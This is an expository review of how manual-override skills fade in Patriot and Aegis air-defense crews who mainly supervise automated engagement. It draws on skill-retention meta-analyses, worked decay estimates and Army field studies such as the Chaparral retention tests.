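# Skill decay in air-defense crews who rarely engage manually

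## What Patriot and Aegis crews do, and which of their skills can fade

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill through lack of use or practice. Air-defense crews face it because their systems can do much of the job automatically. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile system, and the US Navy's Aegis, the combat system of its cruisers and destroyers, can detect, track and engage aircraft and missiles with little human help. Soldiers and sailors supervise from consoles, and the services expect them to step in when the computer makes an error, such as labeling a friendly jet as an incoming missile. Researchers call this supervisory control, in which the operator sets limits, monitors the system and intervenes when needed. A crew can spend years in that role without carrying out a manual engagement, in which the crew itself identifies the target and decides and orders the shot.

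### An ordinary watch

A Patriot battery fights from its engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter that holds the weapons control computer, the radios and the operators' consoles. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes a crew of three. A tactical control officer and a tactical control assistant work the consoles, and a network switch operator runs communications. At battalion level, a tactical director and an assistant coordinate several of these stations.

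The radar and computer do most of the moment-to-moment work. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, the radar searches its sector and tracks what it finds, the computer processes the tracks, and each track is labeled unknown, friendly or hostile. Once a track is labeled hostile, the computer can send a launch command to a chosen launcher. On a quiet shift, the crew watches the displays, checks that the labels make sense, clears equipment faults, sends reports and processes orders from higher command. In a theater of operations, shifts last 12 to 24 hours, according to Drzymala and colleagues. Crews at their home bases do not normally monitor for that long.

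On an Aegis ship, the equivalent is the combat information center, where a team combines the ship's radar, radio and weapons information under the captain's authority. The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know* describes Aegis as a highly automated combination of sensors, computers and weapons. Much of the work on the system is upkeep. The U.S. Navy (2025) says the tasks of its Aegis fire controlmen, the sailors who specialize in the system, include helping to align the combat system, collecting equipment status data and keeping status logs.

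Patriot crews rarely fire. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by the Army engineering psychologist John Hawley, counts eleven Patriot engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, including the two in which Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Most operators in the theater probably took part in none. Crews under repeated missile attack will fire more often than crews did in that short campaign, but firing does not necessarily give them practice in manual engagement. In both Gulf wars, Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while the operators monitored (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, *The Human Side of Automation*, 2005).

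### Who fires: the operating modes

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer supports the engagement, but no missile launches until an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The U.S. Army states in *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* that the operator can override any automatic engagement decision, and Hawley adds that the operator can also abort a missile in flight. A 1987 U.S. Army manual lists automatic and manual identification modes alongside the two engagement modes, so an operator has to keep track of both the engagement and identification settings to predict what the system will do next.

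The engineer Thomas Sheridan devised a ten-step scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. It runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. Patriot's two modes fit neighboring steps near the middle. In semi-automatic mode, at step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. In automatic mode, at step six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto. The difference matters to the crew because a distracted or puzzled operator delays a shot in semi-automatic mode but lets one happen in automatic mode.

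Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s built to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it can more easily mistake one kind of object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of the engagement. Hawley, who took part in the early development studies, objects less to the speed than to the design, because automatic operation is mostly all-or-none and gives operators few points at which to influence the engagement logic while it runs. The authority to override the system is useful only if the crew has the skill to do it, and Hawley judges that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect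 fully automated.

Aegis operators shape the automation in advance. According to a training text hosted by Integrated Publishing, they manage the radar, decision and weapon-control programs through "doctrine statements", which define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. A hypothetical statement could cover any track above a certain speed that closes on the ship from a certain direction. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the manuals of ship combat systems in general, calls for a description of air-defense performance in both automatic and semiautomatic modes. It also refers to crews entering doctrine by hand to adjust how the system reacts. So to foresee what the system will do with an odd track, someone on the Aegis team also has to remember which statements are active and work out whether the track satisfies one of them.

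Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, classes Patriot and Aegis as human-supervised autonomous weapons in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Once activated, both can select and engage targets on their own, and he writes that both can revert quickly to human control. The crew can switch the console to manual quickly, but whether they can take over the work as quickly depends on what it demands of them.

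### Overriding the system on one track

Suppose a Patriot battery is running in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. A new track appears, and the computer classifies it as a missile. No other unit has reported a launch, and a friendly flight is due back through the same sector. To prevent a mistaken shot, the crew has to do five things before the system completes its engagement sequence.

1. **Notice.** The officer or the assistant has to pick the track out from everything else on the display. One of them also has to remember that the system is in automatic mode, so that waiting amounts to firing.
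2. **Question the classification.** The crew compares the track's speed, height and path with those of a real missile, and considers whether interference or a radar fault could have produced it. Hawley reports that since 2003 the Army has taught trainees to query the system in order to confirm or reject its classification.
3. **Consult others.** The crew calls battalion. The battalion's tactical director can raise the identity of the track with brigade on a voice circuit that the U.S. Army sets aside for identification, and other radars may have a better view.
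4. **Decide.** If the answers are late or contradictory, the tactical control officer has to weigh the chance of killing a friendly pilot against the chance of letting a real missile through to the people and equipment the battery protects.
5. **Carry out the console steps.** Someone selects the right track and orders the system to hold fire or, if a missile is already in the air, to abort it. A correct decision on the wrong track, or one that comes a few seconds late, does not help.

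An Aegis team faces much the same sequence, except that its members may also need to change or suspend a doctrine statement. In both systems, one poorly performed step can make the whole effort fail, though a second person can sometimes correct it. Many of the soldiers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed were fairly relaxed about track identification because the procedure has redundancy and nobody has to identify a track alone. But they said this comfort disappears when an operator does not know how different aircraft and missiles move, when the primary communications link is lost, or when several tracks, faults and orders arrive together.

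### Procedural, cognitive and crew skills

The last step in the example depends mainly on procedural skill, which means knowing how to carry out a sequence of actions. Questioning the classification and deciding depend on cognitive skill, which means judging, diagnosing and choosing. Consulting others depends on crew skill, which means coordinating who reports, who challenges and who decides. Noticing something odd depends on both attention and knowledge of what a normal picture looks like.

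Hawley and colleagues use the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's division of an operator's work into practiced actions that need no conscious control, tasks that follow a stored rule, and problem-solving where no rule applies. Computers take over most of the practiced actions and many of the rule-following tasks, but the problem-solving stays with the human. Crews therefore keep the hardest part of the job and lose much of the routine handling through which earlier operators got to know their equipment. The boundaries between the categories also shift with experience. A novice consciously recalls a rule for tasks that a veteran does without thinking, and an operator who has gone a long time without practice may go back to recalling the rule, which is correct but slow.

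Automation also reduces how often crew members need to talk to one another, and Hawley and colleagues warn that their coordination may have decayed by the time an emergency requires it. They draw this conclusion from research on automated systems in general and give no measurements from Patriot crews.

Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and had them rank eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with a mean score of 6.9 out of 8. Excessive trust in the computer's recommendations (automation bias) scored 3.0. The more experienced soldiers, especially warrant officers, worried more about automation bias than the others did, although the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. These rankings are opinions, and the researchers did not test whether any skills had faded. Soldiers also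 said they had learned much of what they knew about the system by studying on their own during deployments, when they had both the time and the equipment, so a long quiet period can build system knowledge even though other skills may fade.

### Decay and the problems that resemble it

When a crew fails to stop a bad shot, skill decay is one of several possible explanations. The others need different remedies, and telling them apart requires finding a comparison that would reveal each one.

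| Problem | When it sets in | Comparison that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | Over weeks, months or years without practice | The same person scores lower after the gap than at the end of training |
| Failing vigilance | Within a single watch | The same person misses more late in the watch than early, and recovers with rest |
| Loss of situation awareness | Within minutes | The operator performs correctly once a colleague supplies the current picture |
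| Skill never learned | During initial training | The operator already fails at the end of training |
| Turnover | Whenever people leave the crew | Individuals keep their scores, but the unit's average falls as newcomers replace them |

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching and to respond when something changes. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. A Patriot shift is much longer than that. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. An operator can lose it while every trained skill remains intact. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts how the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which fired on two friendly jets in December 2024, lost situation awareness and the crew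 failed to restore it.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center at Fort Bliss, treated several of these as one problem in 2004. Writing about the previous year's friendly-fire incidents, he asked how to establish vigilance at the proper time, given "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His remark describes the job well but doesn't show what causes the panic. The boredom suggests a vigilance problem, but the panic could come from an operator who has no current picture, has forgotten the console steps, or never learned them. Hawley uses the remark twice in the same paper, first to illustrate failing vigilance and then to describe the crew's scramble to regain situation awareness. He treats the gradual loss of control proficiency as a further, longer-term consequence, which Vane does not mention in his question.

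Part of the confusion comes from the idea of being "out of the loop", which means being less familiar with the situation and the system because automation does the work. This unfamiliarity can develop within one watch, as an operator loses track of the situation, or over years, as proficiency fades. A takeover that goes badly looks much the same either way. Vigilance also overlaps somewhat with skill decay. Drzymala and colleagues treat it as a skill that may diminish over time and is hard to train outside a deployment. A person's capacity for sustained attention might therefore decay over months, while attention also drops and recovers within each shift.

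Poor initial training and turnover are the easiest problems to mistake for skill decay, because all three leave unskilled operators at the console. Hawley argues that Patriot training before 2003 was too short and relied on rote drills, and that Army personnel practices move operators on before they become proficient. If he is right, many crew members had little proficiency to lose, and a longer initial course or a rule that kept crews together would help more than extra refresher training.

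### Measuring the loss

The retention interval is the time between the last practice of a skill and its next test or use. If an operator last practiced holding fire on 1 March and next has to do it on 1 September, the interval is six months. Each of an operator's skills has its own interval. An operator who stands watch every day has an interval of hours for reading the display and perhaps many months for overriding the computer, so calling a crew "current" means little without naming the skill.

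Researchers often express the size of the loss as an effect size, written *d*. It is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

*d* = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose operators average 80 points at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 10, and 70 points six months later. Then *d* is (70 − 80) ÷ 10, or −1.0. A negative *d* means scores fell. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 84 percent of newly trained operators would outscore the average operator six months after training. With a *d* of −0.5, about 69 percent would.

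Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare a test scored in points with one scored in seconds, if they set the signs so that a slower time counts as a loss. Because of that division, the same ten-point drop gives a *d* of only −0.5 if the standard deviation is 20. And *d* doesn't measure whether a crew still meets the standard the job requires. A crew that began far above the minimum can lose a full standard deviation and still stop a bad shot in time, but half that loss may be too much for a crew that barely passed its certification.

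## How fast unused skills fade in controlled studies

Psychologists have measured this loss for more than a century, at first on themselves. One, named Swift, learned to type over 50 days, stopped for a little over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Another early investigator practiced typing daily for five months, then tested himself 25 years later and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, finds that people's first attempts after the gap in these cases usually fell short of their old standard. They relearned the skill, however, in much less time than they had first needed. Quick relearning can help a battery that has a few days' warning, but a pilot whose aircraft the computer has mislabeled depends on the crew's first attempt.

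### Why skills fade, and why some last

Researchers have offered two main explanations for the loss. The first is that practice strengthens a person's memory of the correct movement, which then weakens without use. The second is interference, in which things learned later make the older skill harder to retrieve. If interference is the cause, what a person does during the gap may matter more than its length. An operator who spends six months accepting correct labels from the computer is practicing acceptance, and could find it harder to recall how to override a label than one who spent those months on leave.

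Retrieval also depends on cues, so people tend to remember best when the test conditions resemble those in which they learned. A soldier who learned to hold fire in a classroom, where an instructor announced each problem, has few of those cues when a problem arises unannounced at three in the morning.

Heavily practiced routines last longer because they come to need less thought. In a common three-phase account of skill learning, learners first work through the rules step by step, then apply them with few errors, and finally perform quickly with little attention. Accuracy levels off before the last phase is complete, so two trainees with perfect scores can differ a good deal in how automatic the skill has become. Tatel judges that most people never reach the last phase during training, with the exception of military recruits, who repeatedly take apart and reassemble their weapons. Instructors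 could drill the console steps for holding fire in the same way, through overlearning, or continued practice after the first correct performance. Deciding whether a strange track is really a missile is harder to drill because the problem changes each time.

### Three estimates of the average loss

The best-known estimates come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur, Bennett and colleagues narrowed about 3,600 citations to 53 articles that reported performance at the end of training and again after a period when people did not use or practice the skill. These articles yielded 189 independent data points, 88 percent of them from laboratory studies. The researchers gave larger samples more weight.

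In Arthur and colleagues' summary, the loss grows from a *d* of about zero on the day training ends to about −1.4 after more than a year. At −1.4, roughly 92 percent of newly trained people would outscore the average person tested after the gap. The researchers describe this as people performing at less than 92 percent of their former level, which doesn't follow from the statistic. The −1.4 is also less certain than its frequent use suggests, because their own breakdown by length of gap gives −1.27 for more than a year, based on three data points.

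Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, analyzed a narrower pool of workplace-relevant training and laboratory studies designed to generalize to it. Across 111 independent effects from 35 manuscripts, the average loss was −0.38. Loss within a day was negligible, at −0.08. After longer gaps it ranged from −0.24 to −0.84, with no clear linear relationship to gap length. In a regression with several factors, however, longer gaps did predict greater loss, as did heavier cognitive demands and tasks with a fixed sequence. Wang and colleagues published the work as a book chapter in 2013.

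*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) is the largest analysis, pooling 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Earlier researchers had grouped the time without practice into bands, but Tatel and Ackerman measured it in months and fitted a line to the results. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, while speed and scores that mix speed and accuracy each fell by 0.06. On average, people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores.

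The monthly decay rates for accuracy and speed differ by less than the uncertainty around them, even though those half-lives make accuracy look much more fragile. Much of the gap between the half-lives exists because training improved accuracy less than speed. In the dissertation, the average gain was 1.49 standard deviations for accuracy and 1.89 for speed, so a smaller loss was enough to erase half the accuracy gain.

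### Why the estimates disagree

The three teams pooled different tasks. To test how much this matters, Tatel applied the 1998 formulas to studies from 1998 or earlier, but included only skills with a physical, non-verbal component. The table compares his accuracy results with those of Arthur and colleagues and gives the number of data points in brackets.

| Gap since training | Arthur and colleagues, all tasks (*d*) | Tatel's rerun, motor tasks only (*d*) |
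|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 0.02 (3) | included in the next row |
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| Over 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

The two columns differ most in the first week, where both have plenty of data. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of a full standard deviation, and Tatel found almost none. Tatel suggests that the 1998 figure reflects artificial tasks, such as memorizing nonsense syllables, that people forget within days. The columns nearly agree at one to three months. Beyond that, both have so few data points that one unusual study can change the results substantially.

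The analyses also differ in the gaps they cover. By Tatel's count, about half of the data points in the 1998 analysis came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2 percent from gaps of more than a year. Wang and colleagues had none longer than 180 days. An analysis that covers only a few months, with different tasks in each band of gap lengths, can easily miss a real trend. The inclusion rules differed too. Arthur and colleagues converted more kinds of reported statistics into effect sizes than Wang did, and the two analyses share only eight articles. Arthur and colleagues required a gap with no practice, but Tatel accepted studies in which people had occasional chances to perform the skill.

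Tatel and Ackerman's approach uses every gap at its actual length, but it requires them to assume a shape for the decay. Earlier reviewers had expected skill to drop quickly and then level off. Tatel tried curves as well as straight lines. The curves fitted no better for speed or mixed scores. They fitted somewhat better for accuracy, but they implied that skill recovers at some point during disuse, so he rejected them. The straight line works as a summary of average decay over several months. It is little guide to the first few days, where the three analyses differ most, or to anything after the first year.

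For gaps of about half a year, the studies' estimates are closer than their headline figures suggest. Wang and colleagues report a change of −0.71 standard deviations for gaps of 90 to 180 days, and Tatel's line gives −0.72 at six months. Arthur and colleagues report a larger loss, −1.39 for 91 to 180 days, based on seven data points. A reasonable reading of all three is a loss of between two-thirds of a standard deviation and a little over one.

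### An operator idle for 3, 6, 12 and 24 months

Tatel's dissertation gives enough detail to turn these averages into a forecast. Suppose a class of Patriot operators finishes training on the console steps that hold fire on a track. In this invented example, the class averages 80 out of 100 for accuracy, with a standard deviation of 10, and takes 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5. One operator who is exactly average on both measures then stands watch regularly but never practices holding fire again.

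Tatel's regression gives the expected loss as:

*d* = intercept + (monthly change × months without practice)

For accuracy, the intercept is −0.25 and the monthly change is −0.08. For speed, they are −0.14 and −0.06. These rounded coefficients give an accuracy loss after 12 months of −0.25 − (0.08 × 12), or −1.21. Tatel reports −1.18 because he used unrounded coefficients, and the table uses his figures.

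| Months without practice | Accuracy (*d*) | Expected score | Speed (*d*) | Expected time | Footing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.48 | 75 | −0.33 | 21.7 seconds | Inside the data |
| 6 | −0.72 | 73 | −0.52 | 22.6 seconds | Inside the data, but few studies go further |
| 12 | −1.18 | 68 | −0.90 | 24.5 seconds | Thin |
| 24 | −2.12 | 59 | −1.66 | 28.3 seconds | Extrapolation |

After three months, the operator has kept about two-thirds of the accuracy gained in training. After a year, the operator has kept about a fifth of that accuracy gain and roughly half of the gain in speed. Whether 68 points and 24.5 seconds are good enough depends on how much time the operator has before the system fires.

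The lower rows deserve much less confidence than the upper ones. Of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main data set, 44 percent were shorter than a week, only 29 were longer than six months, and 14 were longer than a year. He left the two longest, of five and ten years, out of the regression because they would have skewed the line. The longest remaining interval was 24 months, so the last row is at the very end of the range, where there are few data points. Its predicted accuracy loss of 2.12 is also larger than the average gain of 1.49 from training, which would implausibly leave the operator less accurate than before the course. The line must flatten somewhere between one and two years, and Tatel's table of remaining accuracy gains stops at 15 months, when about 5 percent is left.

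The line is also flawed at its start, where an intercept of −0.25 puts the operator a quarter of a standard deviation below the end-of-training level before any time has passed. A plausible reason is that people lose a little skill quickly and then decline more slowly, which a straight line cannot reproduce.

Even where the data are good, the forecast is an average across very different tasks. The length of the gap explained only about 14 percent of the variation between studies in accuracy and 5 percent in speed. After allowing for the gap, Tatel estimates that the true effects on accuracy still vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.65. If these effects follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them would fall between roughly −2.5 and +0.1 after a year. An instructor who knows only that an operator has been idle for 12 months therefore can't tell whether the loss is severe or negligible.

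Knowing the kind of task improves the estimate a little. Accuracy fell by 0.16 a month on artificial laboratory tasks and by about 0.05 on real-world tasks. With only the real-world figures, the operator's expected change after a year is about −0.9 instead of −1.2. The results for military and transportation tasks conflict. Accuracy showed almost no further decline with time (66 effect sizes), but speed fell by about 0.14 a month (22 effect sizes). These tasks include marksmanship, flying, driving and starting a tank engine, and the group is too small and varied to give a rate for console work.

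The operator in the example also uses the skill less than many of the people Tatel studied. Participants who had occasional opportunities to perform the skill had a monthly loss in accuracy that was 0.06 smaller. Tatel suspects that some researchers never reported such opportunities. A person who never practices may therefore lose skill faster than the table predicts.

### When the test is also practice

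Of the 1,352 effect sizes in Tatel's dissertation, 378 were positive, meaning people performed better after the gap than at the end of training. Most of these came from gaps of a week or less, when the retention test may act as extra training. The other 122 came from longer gaps, even though weeks of disuse should not improve a skill.

Tatel's main explanation is that people relearn during the test. A retention test usually has several trials, and people recover quickly once they start. In his example, a golfer returns after a long break and takes ten putts. The first misses by more than two feet, and the other nine stop within six inches of the hole. If the researcher reports only the average, the golfer seems to have forgotten almost nothing. Tatel used the first trial or first block of trials wherever he could, but many researchers reported only one score for the whole test. In continuous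 tasks, such as keeping a cursor on a moving target, people can relearn even within one trial.

An operator who has to stop a bad shot gets one attempt, with no chance to warm up. Suppose an evaluator gives a crew ten simulated misclassifications in an afternoon, and the crew fails the first two and handles the other eight. The 80 percent score would fairly measure how well the crew performs after a short refresher, but it would badly overstate what the crew could have done that morning without warning.

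*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) describes an experiment in which 150 people learned four tasks, including two air traffic control simulations, and were tested again after a month. Different ways of measuring and analyzing the same performances produced biased estimates of how much skill people had lost, especially when they relearned during the test. Air traffic control is closer than golf to working a Patriot display, since both involve watching tracks and acting on them, but a month is short compared with the gaps that concern air-defense crews.

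Testing the same people repeatedly also leads researchers to underestimate how much skill fades without practice. If they test people after one month and again after six, the first test gives those people practice, so the six-month score no longer reflects six months of disuse. Tatel recommends testing a separate group at each interval, but units rarely have enough crews for that, and a commander who wants crews to stay sharp has no reason to avoid the extra practice.

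People can also trade speed for accuracy, so a rusty operator may make no more mistakes than before but take twice as long. Counting errors alone would miss that slowdown. In Tatel's data, 16 of the 122 unexpected improvements came with a decline on the other measure, and among studies that reported both, changes in speed and accuracy were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.16). For an operator overriding a Patriot in automatic mode, a correct but slow decision is a failure, so neither measure is enough alone. Scores that combine the two look like a better match, and Tatel's regression predicts a change of −1.33 for them after a year, although 150 of the 180 effect sizes behind that prediction come from medical and dental tasks.

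These problems mostly lead studies to understate the loss on a first attempt, though it is unclear by how much. Among accuracy measures, however, published studies showed a steeper decline over time than unpublished ones, so publication may favor studies with large long-term losses and overstate the decline.

### Judgment

Tatel and Ackerman's estimates apply only to skills with a motor component. The dissertation defines a procedural skill as a learned action that produces a physical, non-verbal result. Intubating a patient, assembling a rifle and typing all qualify, but reciting the steps of a procedure or recognizing the right answer on a written test does not. Only the console work clearly fits this definition among the five steps in an override, and it is probably the easiest of them.

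The older meta-analyses do include cognitive tasks, and Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more skill on them (−1.15) than on physical tasks (−0.75). Wang found the greatest losses on tasks with moderate cognitive demands and little physical effort, which fairly describes watching a radar display, and the smallest on tasks that demanded physical effort and little thought. On this evidence, the judgment needed for an override could fade faster than the ability to carry out the button presses, and the worked example would then underestimate skill loss across the whole job.

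The size of the difference is uncertain, however. The 1998 comparison combines gaps of every length, and its cognitive and physical tasks also differed in other ways. Of the 109 cognitive data points, 61 came from artificial laboratory tasks that were continuous and scored for accuracy. Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on each of these kinds of task separately, so the laboratory tasks may explain some of the apparent fragility of cognitive skill. They also focused on cognitive and physical tasks, leaving later researchers to study whether perceptual skills, such as telling one kind of track from another, fade at a different rate.

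Cognitive skills might also last longer because people can rehearse them in their heads. An operator sitting on a bunk can imagine a returning jet with a faulty transponder and work out whom to call, but can't fully practice a physical movement. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people rehearsed mentally during the gap, so their −1.15 describes people who, as far as the researchers knew, did not do this. The Patriot soldiers who told Drzymala and colleagues that they studied the system on their own during deployments may lose less judgment than that figure implies, depending on what they studied. Reading about the radar isn't the same as deciding under time pressure that the computer is wrong.

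### Complex tasks learned over longer periods

An override is also more complex than most tasks in these experiments, and complexity seems to slow the loss. In Tatel's data, each step up in the number of separate actions a task required reduced the monthly loss in accuracy by 0.03. Wang and colleagues found average losses of 0.50 on tasks with few components and 0.26 on tasks with many. One explanation is that complex tasks take more effort to learn, and that this effort makes the memory last longer. Tatel warns that the result is hard to interpret because the real-world tasks in his data were also the more complex ones. People may remember realistic tasks better.

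People can also lose more skill on complex tasks. Wang and colleagues rated tasks by how much people had to sequence and time their actions, and found that the loss grew from −0.29 for low-rated tasks to −0.45 for high-rated ones. An override requires several actions in the right order within a few seconds, so it resembles the high-rated tasks.

*Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill* (Arthur, Day and colleagues, 2007) is one of the closest laboratory parallels to air defense. Volunteers trained on Jane's Fleet Command, a computer simulation of naval warfare that the U.S. Naval Academy has also used for training. Players directed ships, aircraft and submarines and managed radar and weapons. They gained points for destroying enemy forces and completing assigned goals, and lost points for destroying friendly or neutral forces. The final analysis included 192 of the 236 people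 who began. After a baseline mission and nine one-hour training sessions, they stopped for eight weeks. They then played a mission they had already practiced, followed by a harder, new one with unfamiliar forces and two simultaneous attacks to defend against.

The second test, a new mission, is more relevant to a crew facing a misclassified track. It measures transfer, the ability to apply old skills to a situation that training did not cover, while repeating a practiced mission measures retention. Misclassifications are by nature surprising, so an operator who can still perform a familiar drill may not cope with the next one.

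Arthur, Day and colleagues measured general mental ability, knowledge of the game, motivation and confidence. Confidence in one's ability was consistently linked to later performance, but together the measures only weakly predicted performance after the break, and they predicted it worst on the unfamiliar mission. A commander could not reliably use such tests to identify soldiers who would handle a surprise after a quiet deployment. Spreading the initial practice over two weeks instead of one improved retention.

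Everyone in the experiment had the same eight-week break, so it cannot show whether skill loss would speed up or level off over a year of deployment. Participants also played for only about ten hours, far less time than a tactical control officer spends in training. Evidence on highly trained skills left unused for years is scarce. Most older studies used gaps of days, weeks or a few months, and Tatel names the early experiments on typewriting and juggling as the exceptions. Those experiments had only a few participants, and typing has a fixed keyboard and no adversary. It is reasonable to expect a veteran operator to keep more skill than a novice, but these studies do not show how much more.

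### Crew coordination after a break

Controlled studies provide the least evidence on crew skill. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues listed the decay of team skills as a question for future research. Twenty-five years later, Tatel sorted tasks by occupation, complexity and physical demands, but had no category for coordination. The military tasks include using a squad radio, which tests whether a soldier can operate the equipment but not whether the soldier will tell an officer that the system may be about to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

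Individual results can't be applied directly to crews, because a modest loss in each person's skill can become a serious loss for the crew. As a hypothetical example, suppose an override has five steps that must all succeed, and nobody catches anyone else's mistakes. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time in a freshly trained crew, the crew completes the override about 77 percent of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). If a long gap lowers the success rate of each step to 85 percent, the crew completes the override only about 44 percent of the time.

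A crew can make up for some of its members' skill decay if they check one another. An assistant who notices that the officer has selected the wrong track can save the engagement even if both have become slower and less accurate. This protection is lost if people stop speaking up. If Hawley and colleagues are right that automation weakens coordination, a crew may lose the habit of correcting mistakes during the same quiet months in which its members become more likely to make them.

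## How long soldiers and sailors keep what they were trained to do

Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratories. The armed services have also tested their own people on their own equipment to learn whether a soldier who passed the course can still do the job weeks or months later. The US Army began studying the question seriously in the 1970s, when its training command identified skill deterioration as a critical problem.

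### Missile crews in Germany

One of these studies, *Chaparral Skill Retention* (Shields, Joyce and VanWert, 1979), tested 99 newly trained crewmen for Chaparral, a short-range air-defense missile launcher carried on a tracked vehicle. The soldiers trained at Fort Bliss, Texas, and then joined seven battalions in Germany. The study covered six tasks that a new arrival would probably have to do. Three involved powering the launch station up and down. The others were checking the vehicle before operations, installing a field telephone, and setting up the display that alerted the crew to targets.

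Each soldier took hands-on tests a day or two before graduation and again on reaching Germany, an average of about 50 days later. Squad leaders then trained the soldiers until they got every step right. One group repeated the tests and training after a month, another did so after two months, and a third did neither. All three groups took a final test four months after the first training in Germany.

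Scores did not fall between graduation and arrival. On four of the six tests they rose slightly, though the increases were not statistically significant. Shields and colleagues suspected that the soldiers had learned from the graduation test, because the examiners told them which steps they had missed. After the training in Germany, scores declined slowly, and the average on each task never dropped below 80 percent of the scored steps.

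This is good news for Chaparral crews, but much of it depends on how the researchers ran the tests. The soldiers worked from the technical manual throughout, which an operator with a few seconds to stop an engagement can't do. Shields and colleagues thought the soldiers would probably have needed training much more often without the manual. Most tests had no strict time limit, and the experts who set the time allowances made them long enough for a slow reader to finish. The researchers acknowledged that timing the soldiers might have revealed a larger loss.

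A soldier passed only by getting every step right, so an average of 80 percent doesn't mean that 80 percent of soldiers could do the task. If a test had ten steps and every soldier missed two, the average would be 80 percent and nobody would pass. The scoring may also have been generous, because squad leaders tested soldiers they had trained, although researchers visited each battalion weekly. The final results, at four months, cover only the 71 soldiers with usable data.

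The study does give one direct measure of how much initial learning matters. For the task of preparing the launch station for power, the researchers fitted this equation:

score on arrival = 43.2 + (0.452 × score at graduation)

A soldier who graduated with 100 would be expected to score about 88 in Germany, and one who graduated with 80 about 79, so a 20-point lead shrinks to nine. The researchers also tested days since graduation as a predictor, but the equation for this task does not include it. Most of the soldiers arrived within a couple of weeks of the 50-day average, though, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect of time.

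None of the six tasks required a soldier to identify an aircraft, decide whether to fire, or stop a shot. Setting up a launcher resembles the upkeep that Patriot crews practice most during a quiet deployment.

### Six weeks after basic training, and other short gaps

Vineberg tested soldiers at Fort Ord, California, in 1974, at the end of basic training and again six weeks later. *The Doing*, Gawron's 2019 review of research on skill retention, reports an average drop of 18 to 26 percent among 200 soldiers. The Chaparral crewmen went slightly longer and had no measurable loss. Their manuals and the feedback they received at graduation may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different tasks and different soldiers.

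Gawron also describes a study by Leonard, Wheaton and Cohen (1976), who tested soldiers 6 and 17 weeks after initial training and found poorer performance after the longer gap. In two 1969 studies, Grimsley trained soldiers on a missile launch control station, a task closer to a Patriot operator's console work. In one, 60 trainees learned on a working station, an unpowered one or a reproduction, and all three groups lost about the same amount of skill. In the other, soldiers who took their first retention test at six weeks got fewer steps right than soldiers who had already taken one at four weeks. The earlier test probably served as practice, a problem Tatel found throughout the laboratory research.

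How long a skill lasts also depends on the kind of task. Sitterley and Berge (1972, also reviewed by Gawron) had people fly simulated space vehicles from launch to orbit and handle emergencies. Their control of the vehicle's path held up fairly well for about three months without practice, but their performance of procedures got much worse after one month and declined sharply again at four. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1960) found a similar pattern in instrument flying, with greater losses on procedures than on tracking, and on emergency procedures than on dynamic ones. Stopping an engagement is an emergency procedure and involves almost no continuous control, the skill that lasts best.

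Digital consoles are a newer case. In *Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operating Skills among Infantry Captains Career Course*, Goodwin, Leibrecht and colleagues examined how well infantry captains remembered how to operate a battlefield computer system. Measures of the captains' experience and knowledge accounted for only 25 to 30 percent of the variation in what they could recall, so a commander who knew an officer's background would still have had to test the officer to find out what had faded.

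### Aptitude

Gawron cites a 1969 study by Fox, Taylor and Caylor in which recruits with lower aptitude needed more training to learn monitoring and rifle assembly. If everyone gets the same course, those recruits will have less skill when the period without practice begins.

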